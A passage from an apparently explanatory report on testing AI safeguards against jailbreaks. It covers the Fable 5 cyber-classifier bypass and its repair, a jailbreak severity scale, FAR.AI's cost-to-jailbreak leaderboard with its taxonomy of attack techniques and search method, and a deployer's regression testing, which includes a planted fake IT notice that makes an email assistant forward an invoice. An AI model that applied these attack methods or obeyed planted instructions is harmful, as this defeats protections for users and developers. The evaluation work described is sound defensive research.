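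A second red team using a different method could test this, provided the blue team never saw its jailbreaks. The test needn't be expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate that running the models in their most expensive round, including the blue team's, would cost $4.31 at commercial prices.

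## Claude Fable 5: repairing a safeguard after release

In June 2026, Anthropic had to update a defence under much more pressure than HASTE or RvB involved. Amazon had found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, and the US government responded with export controls that kept the model offline for more than two weeks.

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations that defend important software. The model is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version, with extra safeguards.

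### From launch to redeployment

Anthropic tested these safeguards extensively before the launch on 9 June. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that outsiders competing for rewards had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. It defined a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or program that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside tester sent single messages asking for help with cyberattacks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the tester added one of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

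Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found its bypass within days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the bypass to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, which he did on 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

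The next day, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. That evening, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without the department's approval. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

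The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic describes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### How the classifiers sort requests

Fable 5's cyber safeguards check requests in two stages. A probe first screens all traffic using the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it works. Anything suspicious goes to a separate language model, and the safeguards combine its result with the probe's to decide whether to block the conversation. If they block it, Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces, as with Fable 5.1.

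Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges, imitations of likely jailbreaks, and attacks from its own automated attackers. On ExploitBench, a test in which the model must write working attacks on known software flaws, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. The test asks for exploits openly, so it doesn't measure how the classifiers handle disguised requests.

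Much security work is dual-use, meaning that it can help both attackers and defenders. After the redeployment, Anthropic published the four categories that its classifiers try to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
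| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, security training | Allow |

Because its classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block anything that doesn't look clearly safe. It calls the harmless requests blocked this way a safety margin, and Fable 5 launched with a much larger margin than earlier models. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets only slightly past the classifiers, where it should reach requests in this margin but not the dangerous ones beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a wide range of them.

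### Whether the bypass gave attackers anything new

Anthropic described the bypass as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Whether this was dangerous depends on what an attacker could already do with other models.

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told them it was narrow and not a full jailbreak, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. But a source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated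 instead of fixing the problem or pausing access.

Anthropic later tried to reproduce the results with weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

If these results are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing new. The results don't show what the technique could have produced on harder code. In an Anthropic test on open-source software, Mythos 5 without safeguards found a way to crash 80.0% of its targets, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic could have applied Amazon's technique to Fable 5 on targets that Mythos 5 can crash and Opus 4.8 can't. Its redeployment post reports no such test, so its claim that the technique exposed no unique capability is well supported only for the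 cases in Amazon's report. The officials who spoke to Axios and to Herrera and Nolan also didn't identify a capability that weaker models lacked.

### What the new classifier blocks

To repair the safeguard, Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic expects any information the model gives to be too vague to help an attacker.

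A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same vulnerabilities. A user might get much the same answer as before, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request. The repair mainly prevents users from applying Fable 5's greater abilities to such requests.

The 99% is evidence for only one of the claims that people might make about the repair:

| Claim | Published evidence | What is missing |
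|---|---|---|
| The classifier blocks the reported technique | A block rate of over 99% | The number and variety of cases |
| It blocks related techniques | No results | A test on variants kept out of training |
| The system resists new techniques | Tests before launch, no known universal jailbreak by 30 June, and a favourable opinion from CAISI | Success rates for adaptive attacks on the new classifier |
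| The cost to legitimate users is acceptable | An admission that false alarms have increased | False-refusal rates before and after |

Anthropic trained the classifier to stop this technique, so the high block rate is roughly what a successful regression test would produce. It is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks related techniques, as the email team's retrained filter showed. Anthropic's classifier may handle them better than that filter did because it targets a behaviour and not just a form of words, but only a held-out test could show this.

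Anthropic writes that CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI's opinion carries some weight because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the export controls. However, its testing is hard to assess because CAISI doesn't appear to have published its results, and Anthropic doesn't describe the attacks CAISI used. The praise also covers the old safeguards, which had let Amazon's technique through, so it isn't evidence that the new ones are better.

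Adaptive attacks on the repaired system would be a more informative test. Anthropic invited such attacks by opening a reporting programme on HackerOne, a platform for security researchers, and FAR.AI later ran its own test of Fable 5. No universal jailbreak had been found by 30 June, but this is weaker evidence because Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about three days.

### The cost in false refusals

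The new classifier flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't report how many. At launch, it had reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback to Opus 4.8, but the fallback rate varied widely between uses. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives a rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test, and reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5.

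Without false-refusal rates, readers can't tell how precise the repair was, because a classifier that blocked every request to fix code would also stop Amazon's technique over 99% of the time.

Anthropic has since loosened some of its safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules to exempt more benign uses and retrained the classifier on them. In September, Anthropic also began to allow some vulnerability discovery in Fable 5.1. A saved test from June that passes only if the system refuses such a request might now fail even though the system is working as intended. Testers therefore need to record the policy behind each expected result and update the test when the policy changes.

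### An automated test of the launch version

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The first version of the study appeared on 16 June, while Fable 5 was offline, so it tested the launch version of the model and can't show whether the repair worked. It is also unclear how much Fable 5's own classifiers affected the results, because Franco accessed both models through a hosted service and didn't model production safeguards such as output filters.

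An open-weight model without safety restrictions wrote the attacks. During each attack, a fast scorer flagged apparent successes. Three models from different companies then judged these, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least two rated the response harmful. This removes many false alarms but can't recover successes that the first scorer missed.

| Type of attack | Attempts on each model | Success against Opus 4.8 | Success against Fable 5 |
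|---|---|---|---|
| Search that branches and keeps the most promising prompts | 7,826 | 11.5% | 6.1% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals | 4,346 on Opus 4.8, 3,766 on Fable 5 | 8.0% | 4.3% |
| Persuasive rewording, without feedback | 7,826 | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes | 46,956 | 0.2% | 0.04% |

In total, Franco confirmed 1,620 harmful responses from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5. These totals aren't quite comparable, because the rewriting attacks covered different subcategories for the two models and a bug cut them short on Fable 5. Without those attacks, the totals are 1,273 and 540, so Fable 5 still gave fewer than half as many harmful responses as Opus 4.8.

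A later revision of the study requires at least four of five judges to agree and reports lower totals of 1,315 and 620. It also adds Fable 5.1, which gave 1,282 harmful responses even though Franco used only half as many types of attack. On matched attacks, Fable 5.1 lost most of Fable 5's improvement over Opus 4.8.

In the first version, the branching search succeeded on only 0.4% of cybersecurity requests to Fable 5, compared with 11.4% for Opus 4.8, yet Amazon found its bypass in the same model within days. Franco's study uses requests for something harmful, such as malware, which the attacks try to disguise. Amazon's researchers asked for help with code, which is harmless in most conversations. A low success rate on the first kind of request is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on the second.

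### Ranking jailbreaks by severity

Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. Many security experts think such guardrails are impossible with current models, and Anthropic warned that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would set a standard that would stop nearly all new releases. If some bypasses are unavoidable, developers and governments need a way to decide which ones require urgent action.

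Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four questions:

| Criterion | Question | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Other models or public tools can do the same |
| Breadth | On how many kinds of target or task does it work? | It works on only one vulnerability |
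| Ease of weaponization | How little effort turns the technique into a working attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The scores add up to one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if, for example, the model has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software or no quick repair is possible. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and an attack that appears in common tutorials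 is CJS-0.

Severity is usually a better guide to repairs than the number of bypasses. Suppose testers find nine minor jailbreaks and one universal one. Fixing the nine would reduce the count by 90% but leave the universal jailbreak, which is the only one attackers need. Each repair can also block more legitimate work. Anthropic intends each severity level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were five, one critical jailbreak would matter as much as 125 low-severity ones.

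Adding the scores can still rank jailbreaks in an odd order. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 4. A public prompt that saves novices a little time on many tasks might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret technique that takes much effort and finds only one type of dangerous flaw, but one no other model can find, might score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. Assessors could raise the secret technique's level but couldn't lower the public prompt's.

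The scale also wouldn't have settled the dispute over Amazon's finding. By Anthropic's account, the capability gain was zero, which makes the bypass CJS-0. Officials who believed the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities would have scored it higher. Both sides would still have needed a test on harder code, preferably run by someone other than Anthropic. The partners also have to agree on what counts as a universal jailbreak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

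Scores can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. The lower score makes sense for a flaw that most organisations have had years to fix. It is less reassuring when a score falls only because competitors have released equally capable models, since the software may be just as vulnerable.

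## FAR.AI: the cost of finding a jailbreak

Part of the CJS scale measures how easily an attacker can obtain a jailbreak. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI launched a similar measure in dollars, the AI Security Leaderboard, which estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models.

The cost of finding a jailbreak can distinguish between systems whose attack success rates are all close to zero. Suppose 2% of attacks work against one assistant and 0.02% work against another. An attacker needs only one reusable jailbreak. If each attack costs $1 to test, finding one costs $50 on average for the first assistant and $5,000 for the second.

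### How the search works

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted most of these instead of copying them, because developers tend to block the exact wording of well-known attacks. A program combines the techniques by fixed rules:

| Type of technique | Number | What it does | How many an attack may use |
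|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request, for example as a gap in a document | Exactly one |
| Augmentation | 21 | Adds something persuasive, such as a false claim of authority | Any number |
| Transform | 17 | Changes the form of the text, for example into a code or an image | At most one |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed message after the model's first reply | At most one |

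These rules allow more than 100 million attacks. The researchers tested 1,500 of them. The program drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. Both sets cover the 23 core strategies roughly evenly, so the red-teamer couldn't just refine the best one.

The attacks are tested on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, and the other half openly state a harmful aim. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain (75%).

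Sending every attack with every request would take 540,000 tests per model, so the researchers drop weak attacks early. An attack must first work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. Attacks that pass both rounds are tested on all 72 requests. This loses few good attacks, since one that works 75% of the time has about a 3% chance of failing the first round.

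### What the search found

FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June and the other three models in the week of 13 July, after Fable 5 had returned with its repaired safeguards. Grok 4.5 comes from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
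| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Estimated above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Estimated above $14,200 |

For Grok and Gemini, the cost is the amount spent on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. The figures imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

The expert found far more jailbreaks than random search with half as many attacks. Three in four of the expert's attacks on Grok were universal in at least one domain, even though the expert hadn't tailored them to any model. Random search and the expert succeeded most in the same domains, so random search was a good guide to where each model was weak, though it didn't reliably show how quickly a skilled attacker could exploit the weakness.

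FAR.AI also tested some older models. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other domain. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had none in any domain, so the test can't show whether Fable 5 and Sol improved on them.

FAR.AI's publicity claims more than these results support. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 bought an attack that worked on Grok in every domain. But $58 was the average cost of a jailbreak that worked in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), has a headline stating that Fable 5 and Sol "did not fail once". However, when the researchers sent each request ten times without any jailbreak, the judge found that Sol had complied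 with one cyber request and Grok with 15 requests.

### What one attacker would expect to pay

A real attacker can stop after finding one jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the expected cost for an attacker who tests one attack at a time, drops it if it fails a quick screen, and stops at the first that proves reliable. The estimate is

expected cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (1/u) × r.

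Here c is the price of one attempt, and s is the share of attacks that pass a screen of eight attempts. Each attack that passes gets another 95 attempts, for 103 in total, which is enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%. The variable u is the share of attacks that pass both stages, so the attacker has to try about 1/u attacks to find one that does. The last factor, r, raises the cost if the successful attacks are near-duplicates.

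Suppose an attempt costs two cents, 10% of attacks pass the screen, 2% pass both stages, and none are near-duplicates. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per attack and tries 50 attacks, which costs $17.50. Without the screen, each attack would take 103 attempts, and the cost would be $103. FAR.AI's estimates show a similar effect:

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
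|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

Gemini costs more to break than Grok in every domain where either broke, whichever method the attacker uses. Which of Grok's domains looks weakest depends on the measure. FAR.AI's announcement lists cyber as the weakest, at $24 per jailbreak, but by expected cost cyber is the most expensive to break of the four domains in which Grok broke.

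The correction for near-duplicates is also debatable. Timm and colleagues argue that ten variations on one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas. But if an attacker picks attacks at random, how soon they find a working one depends only on the share of attacks that work. The overlap matters more to the developer, who may be able to block all ten variations with one repair.

### Why finding nothing gives only a lower bound

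Dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found doesn't work when that number is zero, so Timm and colleagues use the 3/n rule. If 1,000 attacks all fail, the success rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, so an attacker would need at least 333 attempts on average to find a jailbreak. Multiplying 333 by the cost of testing each attack gives a lower bound in dollars.

This bound depends on how many attacks the testers tried. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many on Fable 5 and still found nothing, the bound would have risen to about $142,000 without any change in the model. The bound is the same $14,200 wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok in biology, so it can't show which of those systems is stronger.

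FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold gap compares this bound with Grok's $58 average. Comparing expected costs for both gives a gap of at least 69-fold in cyber and 139-fold in chemistry, but the estimates show no gap in biology. The bound covers only the average cost of a random search through FAR.AI's own collection of attacks. An attacker could get lucky on the first try or use a method outside the collection.

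### How the judge affects the count

GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each response for compliance, relevance and harmful content. Five members of FAR.AI's red team checked a sample of 600 responses. A second review of the disagreements showed that GPT-5.4-mini had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones.

Those misses make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If the error rates held for every attack, one that truly worked on a share p of the requests would have an observed success rate of

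0.764p + 0.023(1 − p).

This reaches 75% only when p is about 98%. In biology, the judge missed a third of real successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67% on average. The ten biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 show that the judge doesn't miss this many successes for every attack. Still, the leaderboard probably undercounts universal jailbreaks, and it may make biology safeguards look stronger than they are.

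Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect comparisons between models, because the judge missed similar shares of real successes for Gemini and Grok 4.3. But the 200 sampled responses from Claude and GPT models included no real successes, so they couldn't measure how many the judge misses on those models. The judge would still have to miss an implausible number to explain the difference between 448 jailbreaks and none.

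The lack of data on false refusals is a larger gap in the evidence. When the researchers sent the harmful requests to Fable 5 without a jailbreak, its safeguards blocked every one before the model could answer. The leaderboard includes no legitimate requests, so it doesn't measure how often the safeguards block those too.

### The Minimal Standard

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that there is no agreed way to judge safeguards or compare them between models. FAR.AI proposes its Minimal Standard for Safeguards as a starting point. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques should reliably get a model to give practical help with the five kinds of harm. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet this standard.

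FAR.AI considers this a fair minimum because other companies already use the defences it requires. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers, including input and output filters, monitors that read the model's reasoning, and probes of its internal activations. Fable 5 and Sol resisted the same attacks, which is good evidence that such protection is possible, though not that it has no drawbacks for legitimate users.

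Passing these tests is much weaker evidence that a model is secure than failing them is that it is insecure. All the attacks are static, and even the follow-ups are written in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because running them on so many attacks and requests would cost too much, though they acknowledge that such methods can work particularly well against the strongest models. The tests also cover only chat, not agents with tools.

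FAR.AI also withheld some attacks, which makes the standard easier to pass. But it gave the developers an unredacted report before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses, and the withheld attacks could later serve as a held-out test of the repairs.

### Replies and a later comparison

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that jailbreaks differ in severity and that the results aren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety. His objection is fair, because Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate or would help an attacker. But Claude and GPT faced the same attacks, so differences in severity can't explain why so many more worked on Gemini. Anthropic attributed its results to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI didn't respond to a request for comment.

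The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has since drafted a rating system that separates cost from severity. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores that closely match those of the CJS scale. Capability gain counts most, so a jailbreak that costs $58 to find could rate lower than one that costs $10,000.

FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major model release. Gray Swan (2026) offers a later comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which launched in December with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, where attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. This doesn't show that Google fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found, because Argon is a newer model and the test measures something else.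 Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which FAR.AI's static attacks hardly test.

Neither organisation is fully independent of model developers. Gray Swan tests models for Anthropic and other developers. FAR.AI tests models for developers before release, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave disclose in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive.

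### Measuring expert time instead

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes for the older model and seven hours for the newer one, roughly 40 times as long. Davies doesn't name either model, so nobody can match these times to FAR.AI's prices.

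The institute's experts had broken every system they tested. Jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. This result, from a test that doesn't depend on FAR.AI's judge, fits FAR.AI's finding that biology was the best-protected domain. More capable models were hardly any harder to jailbreak. Davies attributes the improvement to work on safeguards, which may also explain why Grok 4.5 and Sol, both advanced models, did so differently on the leaderboard.

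At $200 an hour, seven hours of expert time costs $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound for Fable 5. The two figures wouldn't contradict each other even if they were for the same model, because the institute's experts can learn from each refusal, whereas the bound is calculated for an attacker who picks ready-made attacks at random. FAR.AI's prices also leave out the red-teamer's time and the work of building the tools, since they cover only what the developer charges for using the model.

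The two organisations also use different criteria for success. FAR.AI requires a jailbreak to work on 75% of a fixed set of requests, while Davies describes a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user carry out a harmful process over many exchanges with the model. The seven hours may also describe a single search by one team, which luck could have shortened or lengthened, whereas the $58 is an average over 63 jailbreaks.

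Both measures can change while the safeguards stay the same. If Google halved its prices, the cost of jailbreaking Gemini would fall from $278 to $139. If the institute's experts learned a new technique, their times would also fall. Davies treats attack time as a rough measure. Testers who want to track either measure across releases should record the number of attempts and have their current attackers retest an old model.

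## A deployer's regression suite, release gate and monitoring

FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute test models as their developers supply them. As a deployer, the email team adds its own instructions, tools and filters to another company's model, so no published score covers its finished system. It also has to decide again whether to release the system each time one of these parts changes.

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes how a deployer can organise this work, using the example of an assistant inside a clinical research platform. The assistant should explain how to configure the software, refuse to recommend treatments and keep confidential data private.

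### From a discovered attack to a saved case

Zhou divides attack testing into two stages. During exploration, testers or automated attackers look for inputs that make the system break its rules. During consolidation, the team sorts the successful attacks and turns some of them into reproducible cases for the regression suite, much as Google catalogues newly reported attacks.

A reproducible case needs more than the transcript of a successful attack. For example, a tester might get the email assistant to forward an invoice by planting a message that poses as a notice from the IT department. The team saves the message, the mailbox's starting contents, the user's request and the system version. It repeats the attack to measure how often it works, and writes a script that checks whether an invoice left the mailbox. It also saves a genuine IT notice with the same request, so that if a later fix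 blocks every such notice, the test shows a false refusal.

Zhou recommends checking outcomes like this one instead of comparing each response with a stored text, because a model can word a safe answer in many ways. To test for leaks, the team can plant invented names and record numbers in the test documents. A program can then detect a leak by searching the output for them, without putting any real person's data at risk.

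### Which changes call for a retest

Zhou would rerun a frozen suite after any change to the model, the prompt templates or the way the system ranks retrieved documents, and after major updates to the documents themselves. Tests of the filters would run on every change to the code. New tools aren't on Zhou's list, but they matter just as much for an agent. For the email assistant, the rules might look like this:

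| Change | What could go wrong | What the team reruns |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Any behaviour may change | The whole suite, plus a new search for attacks |
| Reworded instructions | A rule loses its force | The whole suite |
| New tool, such as a calendar | Planted text that was harmless can now trigger an action | The whole suite, plus new cases for the tool |
| New data source, such as a shared drive | Attackers gain another place to plant text | Injection cases, with the planted text moved to the new source |
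| New filter or threshold | The filter misses more attacks or blocks more work | Attacks on the whole system, plus legitimate tasks |

To keep testing from delaying releases, Zhou would allow a smaller set of tests after minor changes to a prompt. But it is hard to tell which changes are minor. In tests by Beyer and colleagues, removing the system message alone changed the attack success rate considerably. If the suite is automated and has only a few hundred cases, running all of it is probably safer than guessing whether a change is minor.

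A model's behavior can change without the deployer doing anything. In 2023, the share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as generated fell from 52% to 10% in three months, although the version had not changed. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) cite this finding in *Test Before You Deploy* and report a possible newer case, found by giving 25 programming prompts to several Claude models. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day but failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect a silent change by the provider, but ordinary randomness could also explain the failure, since they ran each prompt only three to five times. A deployer that tests only after its own changes would miss a change by the provider, so the suite also has to run on a schedule.

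### Measured regressions

Newer models often resist attacks better. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the attacks generally succeeded less often against each new generation. But *PandaGuard* (2025) found no consistent improvement over time, and some of Alibaba's Qwen3 models did worse than the older Qwen2.5.

The revised study by Franco has figures for a minor update, from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. These are the attack success rates for the two methods that Franco used on all three models:

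| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both methods together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Branching search, answered prompts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasive rewording, answered prompts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 gave no response to 44% of the prompts, which accounts for much of its advantage under branching search. The gap under persuasive rewording remains when only answered prompts are compared, so Fable 5.1 does seem to have become easier to persuade. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 and therefore defends only the direction of the change, not its size. On child-safety requests, however, the success rate of branching search fell from 10.2% to 5.5% after the update. A deployer would need both the overall rate and the child-safety rate to see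 that the update had mixed effects.

Fine-tuning, in which a deployer trains a model further on the deployer's own examples, can do more damage. Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that even harmless examples weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models separately on two sets of general questions and answers, after removing anything related to safety. They then sent each model 440 unsafe requests. Both models fulfilled substantially more of these requests after training on either dataset.

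A small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's basic safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a version of Llama 3.1 complied with none of the harmful requests in a test before fine-tuning, 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 67.9% after 5,000. These two studies used harmful requests without jailbreaks, so they show a loss of basic safety but don't measure resistance to skilled attackers.

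Specialised training has less predictable effects. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a safety test that uses Japanese medical conversations, compares two Qwen3 models with versions fine-tuned for medicine. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning made three model families less safe but made a fourth, UltraMedical, safer.

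Even copies of a model trained on the same data can differ in safety. Fraser and colleagues trained five copies of a Llama model that differed only in the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. At one stage, the safest copy fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests and the least safe 82%. A deployer therefore has to test the exact copy it will release. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present *SafeTune*, a set of tools for finding and repairing the damage fine-tuning does to a model's safety. They argue that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure this damage, since it isn't in the original model.

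Those tests should include ordinary tasks, because a model that produces nonsense could pass an attack test and still be useless to the firm. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts incoherently and that automated judges are unreliable on such answers.

### A release decision on 500 paired cases

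The email assistant eventually passes its gate, and its regression suite grows to 500 attack cases. Then the supplier offers a new model. The team runs every case on the current version and on a candidate built with the new model. The current version fails 10 cases and the candidate fails 22:

| | Candidate resists | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Current version resists | 474 | 16 new failures |
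| Current version fails | 4 repairs | 6 |

The 480 cases with the same result on both versions say nothing about which is stronger. If the update made no difference, each of the 20 changed cases would be as likely to be a repair as a new failure, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [C(20,16) + C(20,17) + C(20,18) + C(20,19) + C(20,20)]/2²⁰ = 2 × 6,196/1,048,576 ≈ 0.012.

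Here C(20,16) is the number of ways to choose 16 cases out of 20. The calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test. A result this uneven would occur about once in 85 updates that made no difference, so the candidate is probably weaker on this kind of case. The estimated rise is 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 4.1.

The team needs each case's result to do this, not just the totals. The same totals of 10 and 22 failures would give p = 0.0005 with 12 new failures and no repairs, but p = 0.05 with 22 new failures and 10 repairs.

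The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 16 new failures are different wordings of four attacks, and the four repairs are wordings of a fifth, then only five attacks changed, four for the worse and one for the better. The p-value is then 0.375, which is weak evidence of a regression.

The suite may also favor the current version, because the team had repaired it until it resisted most of these attacks, while nobody had adjusted the candidate to them. The candidate might do better against attacks that neither version has faced. The 16 new failures still matter, because attackers may already know the attacks that caused them, but the team should compare both versions on new attacks before concluding that the candidate is weaker in general.

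A large p-value wouldn't show that the candidate is safe to release either. With eight new failures and two repairs, p is 0.11, yet the true attack success rate could have risen by as much as 2.4 percentage points. If a team blocks a release only when p is below 0.05, new versions are most likely to pass when they are tested on very few cases.

### Why one failure can be enough

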